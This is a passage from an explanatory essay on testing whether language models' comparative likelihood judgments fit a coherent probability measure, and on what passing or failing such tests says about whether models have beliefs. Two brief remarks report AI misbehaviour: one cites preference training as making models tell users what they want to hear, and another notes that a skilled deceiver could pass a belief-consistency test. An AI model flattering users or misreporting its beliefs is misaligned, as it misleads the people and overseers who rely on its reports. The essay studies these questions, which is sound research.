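A model that always picks the first option in a comparison gives the same answer however often the tester repeats or rewords the question. Only swapping the options reveals the bias. A tester who finds a certificate should therefore ask again for the judgments in it, making several changes one at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the contradiction disappears |
|---|---|
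| More sessions | Random error |
| Both orders of the two events | A preference for one position |
| A different wording | The wording |
| All the questions in one session | An ordering that varies between sessions, or answers adjusted to match earlier ones |

Repeating the questions is the easiest check, but it may not change the results much. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five passes for 95% of questions, and averaging the passes improved coherence only modestly.

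The result of the one-session check has two possible explanations because the model can see its earlier answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) faces the same difficulty and compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour both in one conversation and in separate ones, with the same settings. Consistency that appears only within one conversation suggests that the model is matching its earlier words. The study also checks whether the self-description or the behaviour changed between the two formats. A tester can do the same with a certificate by recording which of its judgments reverses when the questions share a session.

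Another check compares a model's reports with its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks for a probability in one session and a decision in another. If the model acts on the probability it states, then among cases with the same stated probability, its decisions should not help predict the truth. If they do, the stated probability leaves out information the model used to decide. For comparisons, a tester could have the model choose between bets with equal payoffs on the two claims, and see whether its choices predict outcomes better than its rankings do.

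### Rival accounts of the ordering

If a contradiction remains after these checks, the model may be ranking events by some rule other than a single probability. Two questions can distinguish several such rules. For example, if a model ranks rain above snow, the tester can then ask it to compare "dry or rain" with "dry or snow".

| Account | How it ranks events | Answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|
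| One probability | By the total for their atoms | "Dry or rain" |
| Possibility measure | By their most plausible atom | Equal, if dry is at least as plausible as rain |
| Belief function | By the evidence that establishes them | Either event, or equal |
| Set of probabilities | Only where no member disagrees | "Dry or rain" |
| Support theory | By their descriptions | Depends on the wording |
| Context-dependent ordering | By a probability that varies with context | "Dry or rain" in the same context, possibly the reverse in another |

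**Possibility measures.** A possibility measure gives each atom a number from 0 to 1, with at least one atom at 1, and gives an event the highest number among its atoms. Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, explain that someone who judges this way attends to the most normal situations and neglects the rest. Take 1 for dry, 0.7 for rain and 0.2 for snow. The model would then give these answers:

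- dry over rain (1 against 0.7)
- rain over snow (0.7 against 0.2)
- dry equal to "dry or rain" (both 1)
- "dry or rain" equal to "dry or snow" (both 1)

No probability fits these answers. The second requires P(rain) to be greater than P(snow), and therefore greater than zero, but the third requires P(rain) to be zero. The second also conflicts with the fourth, because subtracting P(dry) from both sides of the fourth gives P(rain) = P(snow).

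Under a possibility measure, adding the same atom to both events can turn a strict judgment into a tie but can never reverse it. Dubois and Fargier call this loss of distinctions the "drowning effect". A test that forces a choice would hide these ties. If the model broke each tie by comparing the atoms that the events do not share, its answers would fit a probability in which each atom is more probable than all the less likely ones put together.

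Even then, the model would be detectable because it would ignore how unlikely outcomes add up. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that many improbable events can have a probable union, which possibility measures do not allow for. In the Boston temperature test, such a model would rank "80 to 85", with a probability of about 29%, above all other temperatures combined, which is coherent but badly wrong.

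A belief function can assign weight to a set of atoms without dividing it among them. The belief in an event is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside it. Suppose the evidence puts 0.7 on "no snow", without favouring dry or rain, and 0.3 on snow. Snow then has a belief of 0.3 and rain has none, so snow ranks above rain. But adding dry to both events reverses the ranking, because "dry or rain" has a belief of 0.7 and "dry or snow" has only 0.3.

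"Dry or rain" is also the complement of snow, and "dry or snow" is the complement of rain. *Comparative uncertainty, belief functions and accepted beliefs* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) shows that orders based on belief functions can change in this way when complements replace the events. A tester can therefore look for pairs in which the model ranks A above B and also "not A" above "not B". If this account is right, the reversals should occur where the evidence favours a union without favouring any of its parts.

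Belief functions still impose rules. *Compatibility of Quantitative and Qualitative Representations of Belief* (Wong, Yao and Lingras, 2013) gives exact conditions for a complete ranking to fit one. The ranking must be transitive, place the certain event above the empty one, and never place a part above the whole. Also, if a whole ranks above one of its parts, it must still rank higher when both are combined with the same event, disjoint from the whole. The possibility example breaks this last rule. Rain ranks above the empty event, so "dry or rain" should rank above dry, but the two are tied. A single question comparing an event with one of its parts can therefore distinguish the belief-function account from the possibility account.

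**Sets of probabilities.** A model may use several probability measures and judge A at least as likely as B only if every measure makes A at least as probable as B. If some measures make A more probable and others make B more probable, the model should answer NONE. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues show that a simple procedure, using only a ranking of the atoms, obeys the same logic. It places A at least as high as B if each atom in B can be paired with a different atom in A that is at least as likely. If dry ranks above rain and rain above snow, the procedure ranks neither dry nor "rain or snow" at least as high as the other, because dry cannot be paired with both rain and snow, and neither rain nor snow is at least as likely as dry.

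Adding an unlikely atom to one of the events helps distinguish EQUAL from NONE. The addition breaks a true tie, but if the model had no judgment about the original pair, it often has none about the new pair either.

This account can explain missing answers but not contradictory ones, because the average of the measures in a finite set fits every judgment that the set supports. Contradictions can still appear if the tester forces a choice, so the tester should ask the same questions with NONE available. If the model then answers NONE to at least one of the questions behind each certificate, a set of probabilities may explain the result.

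According to support theory, listing an event's parts can make it seem more likely. If this affects a model's judgments, the model should choose "74 to 79, or 80 to 85" as more likely than a third event of similar probability more often than it chooses "74 to 85" over that same event.

A belief function can also give a union more than the total for its parts but never less, whereas support theory allows a union described by listing its parts to get less than the total but never more. Both errors occur in stated numbers. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a union of two ranges got more than its parts combined, which a belief function allows. Jev's numbers for three exclusive labels added up to more than 1, which a belief function does not allow.

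The wheel with red and blue sectors makes this a comparative test. If each range ranks below a sector but the union of the ranges ranks above "red or blue", the union is judged more plausible than its parts account for, as a belief function permits. If all three judgments are reversed, the union is judged less plausible than its parts account for, as support theory permits.

**Context-dependent ordering.** The model may also have a coherent ordering in each session, but not the same one every time. Smolin and Wilder tested a related idea with stated probabilities. They had two models reason about a case five times, then sampled several answers from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The initial prompt did not ask for a number, to keep the shared reasoning from dictating the answer.

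Testers can adapt this design to the four critical judgments on five atoms. They sample one piece of reasoning about the temperature, copy it into four new sessions and ask one critical question in each, so the model never sees its other answers. They then repeat the process with new reasoning. If the ordering depends on the reasoning, each group of four answers should fit a probability, apart from occasional errors, even if the majority answers across groups do not. If the contradiction disappears only when the model can see its earlier answers, the model is probably adjusting its later answers to match them.

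### Asking models for imprecise probabilities

Researchers have begun to ask models directly for sets of probabilities and possibility scores. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, used three methods:

- **Intervals.** The model gives the lowest probability it finds plausible for an answer and the highest it finds defensible.
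- **Repeated runs.** The model gives ordinary probabilities five times, and the lowest and highest form the interval.
- **Possibility scores.** The model rates how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is correct. The scores need not add up to 1.

A model that gives England and Wales 50% each may have evidence that they are equally likely, or it may have no information about either. Asking for intervals instead of single probabilities can show the difference, because wide intervals would suggest a lack of information.

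Yang and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which GPT-5 mini had to infer a letter-scrambling rule from examples. They made the puzzle more random by randomly changing letters to lower case, and gave the model more to learn from by adding examples. The interval-based score stayed largely unchanged when they added randomness, but fell roughly in line with the model's errors when they added examples. An ordinary confidence score kept indicating too much uncertainty as the number of examples grew. This suggests that models can report a lack of knowledge separately from randomness in the question.

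The researchers also checked how well each method identified wrong answers. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.73 |
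| Intervals | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Repeated runs | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Possibility scores | 0.87 | 0.79 |

For GPT-5, the differences are about the size of the variation between repetitions of the experiment. Gemini's gains from intervals and possibility scores are clearer. But on unambiguous questions from another dataset, AmbigQA, repeated runs scored 0.60 for Gemini, worse than ordinary confidence at 0.67.

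On the full AmbigQA set, the researchers also compared the model's chosen answer with the answers picked by several decision rules. The rule that picks the answer with the highest lower bound matched best. This is some evidence that the intervals relate to how the model chooses and are not just numbers produced on request.

None of these results shows that models' judgments have the structure of a possibility measure or a set of probabilities. Yang and colleagues asked about individual answers, not unions of answers, so they could not test whether a union's possibility score equalled that of its most plausible part. They also repeated the interval question until the lower bounds summed to at most 1, which enforces a coherence condition instead of testing it.

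Intervals are also a poor substitute for comparisons. Suppose one measure gives dry 0.50 and rain 0.40, while another gives them 0.35 and 0.30. Both rank dry higher, but the intervals, 0.35 to 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.40, overlap. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds its set from several small trained add-ons to one model and chooses an answer only if that answer's interval does not overlap the others. Under that rule, dry would not beat rain. To test whether a set of probabilities fits a model's comparisons, a tester therefore has to ask the model for the comparisons.

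### Near-ties and parts ranked above wholes

The five-atom counterexample rules out a single probability but hardly any of the rival representations. Wong and colleagues prove that every complete ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms fits some belief function. In this case, very small additions to the original weights are enough. The belief function keeps 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 on the atoms and adds 0.01 on each of the sets {2, 4}, {2, 5} and {4, 5}, and 0.04 on each of the sets {1, 3}, {1, 2, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. The weight on a set counts only towards events that contain all of its atoms. The table shows the nine pairs of events that are tied under the original weights.

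| Judgment | Totals |
|---|---|
| {1, 3} over {2, 4, 5} | 14.04 and 14.03 |
| {2, 4} over {1, 5} | 11.01 and 11.00 |
| {2, 3, 4} over {1, 3, 5} | 17.05 and 17.04 |
| {2, 5} over {3, 4} | 10.01 and 10.00 |
| {1, 2, 5} over {1, 3, 4} | 18.05 and 18.04 |
| {4, 5} over {2} | 7.01 and 7.00 |
| {1, 4, 5} over {1, 2} | 15.01 and 15.00 |
| {3, 4, 5} over {2, 3} | 13.01 and 13.00 |
| {1, 3, 4, 5} over {1, 2, 3} | 21.05 and 21.04 |

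For every other pair of events, the original totals differ by at least 1. The additions come to only 0.15, so they don't change those rankings. Dividing all the weights by 28.15 makes them sum to 1.

Unstable answers, a habit of breaking ties in a particular way, or an ordering that shifts between sessions could all produce this pattern, so the tester should investigate these first. If the pattern persists, it is fair to say that one probability agrees with every clear comparison but cannot reproduce how the model separates a few events that are almost equally likely. The pattern doesn't show that the model uses a belief function. Asking about complements would not settle whether it does, because the ranking obeys quasi-additivity and so passes that check.

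If a model ranks "snow" above "rain or snow", it ranks a part above its whole, which is much harder to explain. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) uses a very general framework that covers probabilities, possibility measures, belief functions and ranking functions, which grade how surprising an event would be. Its plausibility values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other, but a part can never be more plausible than its whole. Replacing the single probability with one of these other measures therefore cannot explain the model's ranking.

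The tester should first check whether the model misread the question. If it might have read "snow" as "snow without rain", for example, the tester can replace "snow" with "snow, whether or not it also rains". If the model still ranks the part above the whole across wordings, orders and sessions, it is probably judging something other than how likely the events are. It may be averaging the parts of a union, as people seem to do, or choosing the more typical description. To test for averaging, the tester can add a very unlikely atom to an event. This should lower the event's rank if the model averages, but cannot lower it under any of these measures.

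## What a pass or a failure says about a model's beliefs

Suppose a model compares every pair of events on five atoms, in both orders and several wordings, and one probability measure fits all its judgments. This may not show that the model has credences, because a very short computer program could pass the same test, and most people would hesitate to say that such a program has opinions about the events. The program would store one weight for each atom, add up the weights in each event and print the name of the event with the larger total.

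Philosophers raised the same problem about people long before anyone tested language models. Konek quotes Alan Hájek's parody of a theory called Voodooism, according to which anyone who prefers A to B has more A-favouring than B-favouring spirits inside. A mathematician could prove that people whose preferences obey the usual axioms act as if such spirits were at war within them, but nobody would conclude that rational people contain spirits. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg likewise argue that a fit shows only that an observer can represent a person as having probabilistic credences, not that the person has them.

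### The missing premises

Konek replies that defenders of the inference never relied on the fit alone. For a language model, the complete argument would run as follows:

1. The model's comparisons satisfy certain conditions, such as Scott's.
2. Whenever comparisons satisfy those conditions, some probability measure fits them.
3. A set of numbers counts as a system's credences if it does a particular job.
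4. The measure in step 2 does that job.

A test can establish step 1, and Scott's theorem establishes step 2. The dispute is about the job in step 3, and Konek describes three views of it.

Koopman and others treat credences as a way of measuring comparisons, much as metres are a way of measuring lengths. Someone who knows a model's credences can calculate comparisons that the model has not yet made. On this account, a model that passes has credences, because having credences just means having comparisons that numbers can represent. But the account assumes that the model's answers express opinions. The short program prints the names of events, and the account leaves open whether that output expresses any comparative judgment.

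For Ramsey, de Finetti and Peter Walley, credences encode the prices a person finds fair. Konek gives the example of an urn of ten balls, between three and seven of them black, and a bet that pays £10 if a ball drawn at random is black. A person might pay up to £3 for the bet and sell it for no less than £7, which puts their credence that the ball is black between 0.3 and 0.7. Comparisons alone don't show prices, so a pass is evidence that a model has credences of this kind only if its bets follow its rankings. A tester has to check separately that the model prefers a bet on A to an equal bet on B whenever it judges A more likely.

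On this decision-based account, any prices for bets, however foolish, are enough for having credences, because some set of numbers encodes them. For the credences to be probabilistic, the prices must do more than avoid a guaranteed loss. Someone who never pays more for a bet than a penny below its worst payoff would offer at most £1.99 for a bet that pays £2, £3 or £4. Nobody can make a certain profit from this person, but no set of probabilities yields these prices, because the bet's expected payoff is at least £2 under every probability.

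David Lewis and Patrick Maher are interpretivists, who hold that a system has the beliefs that make best sense of it. Maher starts from a person's preferences. Konek's version, epistemic interpretivism, starts from the person's comparisons and looks for the estimates that best justify them. In Konek's example, a grandmother predicts the weather from a feeling in her bones and the behaviour of the cows. A weather app gives a better than even chance of rain this evening, which is a good reason to hold her opinion. Epistemic interpretivism selects the estimates that justify her opinions as strongly as possible and, among those, the ones that come closest to being rational, even if they are not in her head or in any app.

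A probability measure that fits a model's judgments meets both requirements, so on this account too a pass is enough for the model to have credences, provided again that its answers express opinions. The account also assigns credences to systems that fail. Konek imagines someone who thinks that one of two outcomes must happen but judges each no more likely than the impossible event. No probability measure fits these judgments. If squared differences measure the distance from rationality, the best numbers are 1/3 for each outcome, 1/3 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain event. On this account, these numbers are the person's credences, even though they are incoherent.

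### What the comparisons leave open

Even a complete ranking usually fits a range of measures, and the differences between them can matter. Konek illustrates this with two blood tests.

| Result | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 11/36 | 20/64 |
| Only the first positive | 22/36 | 33/64 |
| Only the second positive | 1/36 | 4/64 |
| Both negative | 2/36 | 7/64 |

The two measures rank all 16 events in the same order. Under one, the second test has a 1/3 chance of being positive whatever the first shows, so the first result is no evidence about the second. Under the other, a positive first result raises the chance of a positive second from 37.5% to 37.7%. The comparisons therefore don't settle whether one result is evidence for the other, and Konek concludes that someone who makes only comparisons has no opinion on that question. To find out how a language model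 would respond to new evidence, a tester has to ask it about that directly.

Numbers that aren't probabilities can also represent the same comparisons. Konek points out that replacing every probability *p* with e^*p* keeps all the comparisons the same. On the new scale, the number for "either of two disjoint events" is the product of their numbers instead of the sum. In the Boston example, dry weather gets about 1.63, rain 1.62 and "dry or rain" 2.64. If credences only have to record comparisons, the additive scale is more convenient than this one but no more correct.

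Lyle Zynda accepts this consequence. In Konek's account of Zynda's view, people are more confident of some things than of others, and saying that someone believes something *much* more strongly must reduce to such comparisons. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out information that explains behaviour. Suppose Ashan and Bilal both think rain more likely than not, but only Ashan takes an umbrella. The natural explanation is that Ashan is more confident of rain. But if each has only a private ranking, we have no common scale for comparing their confidence. The objection also applies to a single person over time. A blow to the head might make Sherlock Holmes surer that Moriarty is in London without changing how he ranks any two propositions.

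More comparisons can resolve much of this. Ashan may judge rain as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn with 99 black balls and one white, while Bilal judges it as likely as drawing one from an urn with 51 black and 49 white. The urn gives them a common scale, and it would also show a change in Holmes's confidence, as long as his ranking includes it. A tester can compare two language models' confidence in the same way, using the slots of a wheel. If one model ranks a dry day above 20 slots out of 28 and another ranks it below 15, the first is more confident of a dry day by any standard that treats the slots as equally likely.

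### When coherence asks too much

Meacham and Weisberg also object that the theorems don't apply to real people, whose comparisons violate the conditions. Konek replies that those conditions are for having *probabilistic* credences, and that having credences of some kind requires much less. Some assignment of numbers matches a complete ranking if and only if the ranking is transitive. For an incomplete ranking, it is enough that no chain of "at least as likely" judgments leads from one event to another that the person ranks strictly above it. The five-atom counterexample meets this standard, so a system that produced it would have credences on the measurement account, though not probabilistic ones.

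This reply has a drawback, because such numbers carry no information beyond the order. *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott, 2020) discusses this problem for comparativism, the view that degrees of belief are grounded in comparisons. People seem to be twice as confident of one thing as of another, or only slightly more confident, and a ranking alone cannot explain what that means. Comparativists usually explain it by analogy with mass. One object has twice the mass of another if it balances two duplicates of the other joined together. For belief, the union of disjoint events takes the place of joining objects, so event A is twice as likely as event B if A is exactly as likely as the union of two disjoint events that are each as likely as B.

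The analogy with mass works only if unions behave like addition. Comparativists have traditionally guaranteed this by requiring the full set of probabilistic conditions, including Scott's. Elliott objects that ordinary people do not meet such a strict standard but still appear to have beliefs that differ by meaningful amounts. Elliott develops a suggestion of Ramsey's and replaces the full set with weaker, non-probabilistic axioms that are only as strong as the analogy requires. Elliott does not claim that people satisfy even these axioms, and does not offer them as a defence of comparativism.

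The proposal allows a language model's beliefs to fall between a coherent credence function and a mere ranking. Suppose a model treats the 28 slots of a wheel as equally likely, ranks collections of them by size, and judges dry weather as likely as 14 slots and rain as likely as seven. In a clear sense, the model then considers dry weather twice as likely as rain. A contradiction among a few near-ties in a temperature forecast would not obviously change that. A tester who found such a contradiction could therefore check whether the model still matches events to slots consistently before concluding that its confidence has no scale.

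### The debate about language models

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to report their own uncertainty honestly, and a model that imitated an expert could give well-calibrated numbers without doing so. Keeling and Street also take these attributions to be about the same kind of psychological states that people have, which help cause behaviour. On this reading, a pass is evidence that a model has credences but doesn't prove it, because a system could produce coherent comparisons without such states.

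They find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Their main argument is an inference to the best explanation. A model can find its way through an environment described in text and then describe the layout. One explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are, and another is that it has learned statistical patterns in language that suffice for the task. Researchers have also trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But a probe could succeed just as well if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. And even a state that tracks truth might not come in degrees.

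A pass on a demanding comparative test would be some evidence that a model's beliefs come in degrees. If separate answers about dozens of unions all fit one set of weights, an obvious explanation is that the model draws on something like a weight for each atom. The evidence is weaker for a model that reasons before answering, since it may work out new numbers in each session and compare those. The weights might then exist only in the text of its reasoning.

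Comparisons also avoid part of an objection that Keeling and Street raise to inferring credences from repeated answers. Credences should belong to the model, but how often it gives an answer depends on the temperature and sampling method, which the user can choose. They suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible tokens. For one-word replies without reasoning, the temperature changes how often a model picks A over B, but not which it picks more often for a given prompt. The direction of a comparison is therefore safer evidence of the model's beliefs than the choice rate.

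Failing the test might not be a fault. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish an irrational system, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational one, to which the norms don't apply. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational. Coherence norms govern beliefs, and for Hofweber and colleagues a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe you are, but not to imagine it.

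Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on how developers train it. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model may represent the world accurately, but their function is to predict the next token, so a false representation that predicted text more efficiently would not be a defect. They conclude that these models have no beliefs. Developers usually train models further, however, by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and raters can reward truthfulness. This training can give a model's states the goal of truth and so make them beliefs. On their account, coherence norms therefore apply to some models but not others.

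Whether the extra training makes truth the model's standard depends on what it rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the same methods as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If raters reward answers that merely seem true, it is less clear that truth has become the standard. This dispute affects whether a misfit is a failure of rationality or just a fact about the system. The result of a representability test does not depend on it, because whether a probability fits a list of answers is a matter of arithmetic.

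Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model instead of in its answers. They doubted that behaviour would be enough, since the chat models they had in mind did little except produce text, and nobody can pay a model to be honest. They propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
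- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its answers.

All four requirements are matters of degree. Davidson and Lewis made some coherence a precondition for having any beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect perfection from people or models. They also show why no single requirement is enough. One set of probes identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is not enough because too many properties have it. For example, a probe that seems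 to detect what the model takes to be true may instead be detecting what most people in the West believe.

A comparative test covers only part of one requirement. It checks whether judgments about unions are consistent with each other and, with the wording checks, whether they survive rephrasing. It does not test accuracy, uniformity or use. The short program with stored weights shows why use matters in particular, since its weights do nothing except pass the test.

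Interpretivists do not require an internal representation to attribute beliefs to a system. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when someone can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. "Well enough" leaves room for some incoherence, and how much is partly an empirical matter.

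### Successful predictions without full coherence

The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 study, in which a single hidden number per case predicted capable models' answers to 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 about decisions. The cases concerned kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. In Werewolf, for example, the model had to say how likely a player was to be the werewolf and whether it would vote that player out.

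The researchers inferred the hidden number from the likelihood questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they ordered cases correctly, where guessing scores 0.5. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the method to two fields and tested it on the third. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the results. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance.

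Weaker models were harder to predict, and their decisions depended on how a choice was described. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice as acting when the chance exceeds one third, as an error in one direction being twice as bad as an error in the other, and as a bet at odds of 2 to 1. A consistent decision-maker who cares only about the average payoff would decide the same way under all three descriptions. When the choice was described as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. These framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

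These results support rough degrees of belief better than they support a probability measure. The method fits a separate cut-off for each decision, so stretching or compressing the hidden numbers could leave the predicted decisions unchanged. Only the stated probabilities place the numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. For an interpretivist, though, a model whose decisions are this predictable has passed a more relevant test than cancellation.

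*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models' stated probabilities guide their choices. The researchers gave four kinds of medical case to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model stated the probability of a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's decision contained information about the patient that its stated probability did not. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the average squared error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. However, the models' choices mostly tracked their stated probabilities. This was clear in nine combinations and possible in six more, and the only clear exception was Llama's answers about fever in children.

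The study also tested the law of total probability, and most of the models' stated probabilities violated it by far more than a statistical baseline did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The researchers prove that their two conditions are all that an outsider can test without assuming anything about the model's preferences. A model that meets both behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. But the researchers compare a pass to failing to refute the model's report of its beliefs, and note that a skilled deceiver could also pass.

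A model that gives incoherent answers might still contain more coherent information. In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues recovered probabilities from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text within a model. These probabilities were more coherent than those the same models stated, but some of that coherence comes from the method, which imposed the additive rule while it learned to extract them. The result makes it plausible that the models contain the information needed for coherent probabilities, but it does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth requirement without evidence that the model itself uses those probabilities.

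### What each kind of failure costs

How much a failure matters depends on what someone wanted to attribute to the model. The table applies to failures that persist after the checks for random error, wording and order.

| Failure | One precise credence function | Rough degrees of belief | Any belief about the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines many comparisons | Ruled out | Unaffected | Unaffected |
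| Only near-ties conflict | Ruled out | Almost unaffected | Unaffected |
| Clear comparisons conflict, but without a cycle | Ruled out | Badly damaged | Weakened |
| Cycles | Ruled out | Lost within the cycle if the differences are clear | Weakened |
| A part ranks above its whole | Ruled out | Doubtful for those events | Doubtful, unless the model misread the question |
| The ranking changes with the wording | Ruled out across wordings | Survives if the changes are small | Lost if nothing stable remains |

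"Ruled out" in the second column means that no credence function both obeys the probability axioms and matches all the model's comparisons. A pass does not establish that the model has a particular credence function, because several probability measures usually fit its comparisons.

The five-atom counterexample fails only on near-ties, so tiny adjustments to a coherent measure produce numbers that match every judgment. Clear conflicts need much larger adjustments. If a model ranks each of dry, rain and snow above its own complement, every coherent measure contradicts at least one of those judgments by at least 33 percentage points. To match that judgment, the probability of the outcome or of its complement has to move by more than 16 points. The nearest coherent measure would correctly predict all of the near-tie model's clear comparisons but would be seriously wrong about the other model.

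Philosophical accounts also disagree about which failures are worst. On the measurement account, a cycle is worse than ranking a part above its whole, because no numbers can match a cycle, but some numbers can match a transitive ranking that puts a part above its whole. An interpretivist could reasonably say the opposite, because a cycle among three outcomes with nearly equal chances hardly affects any prediction, while a model that confidently ranks "snow" above "rain or snow" may not be judging likelihood at all. Its answers would then not be evidence of beliefs about the weather.

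Dependence on wording is a different reason to doubt that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what to make of a model that seems to accept "seven is larger than two" much more firmly than "two is smaller than or equal to seven". If a model ranks a temperature range differently depending on whether the list merges "74 to 79" and "80 to 85", it may have no definite belief about the range itself. A small effect on near-ties would leave most of the model's ranking intact, but a large effect on clear comparisons would suggest that its attitudes are about sentences rather than events.

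A failure may also show only that the tester attributed the beliefs to the wrong thing. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model (its trained weights) from an instance (the model with a particular text in its context). They found that answers were usually easier to predict from other answers given after the same reasoning than from answers given after different reasoning, though the latter still helped. If the judgments within each instance fit a probability but the judgments pooled across instances do not, the instances may have credences while the model has only a tendency to produce instances with similar ones.

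### The comparison with people

People violate these conditions too. They often rank "A or B" below one of its parts, and many commit the conjunction fallacy. Konek also cites experiments on preferences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people consistently break one of Savage's axioms, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences are often intransitive. If every violation ruled out belief, people would have no beliefs. A language model's failure therefore cannot show that it has no beliefs unless the failure is worse than people's or of a different kind.

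People may be more coherent than the complexity of the conditions suggests. Konek compares satisfying Scott's condition to catching a fly ball. Calculating where the ball will land is hard, but a fielder can catch it by running so that it stays centred in view. Similarly, to be coherent, a mind need not check every possible list of judgments for a contradiction. The short program with stored weights, for example, satisfies every cancellation condition without checking any.

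The comparison with people removes an objection to attributing beliefs to models, but it provides no evidence that models have beliefs. We have independent reasons to think that people have beliefs, even when their answers conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that people share an evolutionary and cultural history, which models lack and which lets people assume a great deal about one another. Keeling and Street add that models learn to reproduce human language, so a model's report of its own confidence may be imitation. Its errors may be imitation too. If a model ranks "feminist bank teller" as more plausible than "bank teller", it may be judging as people do, or it may have learned from text what people tend to say.

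Repeated questioning can give better evidence about a language model than about a person, because a model can start each session with no memory of the last. A person who answers the same question 260 times will remember earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent. It is therefore much easier to find out whether a contradiction among near-ties is real with a model than with a person.
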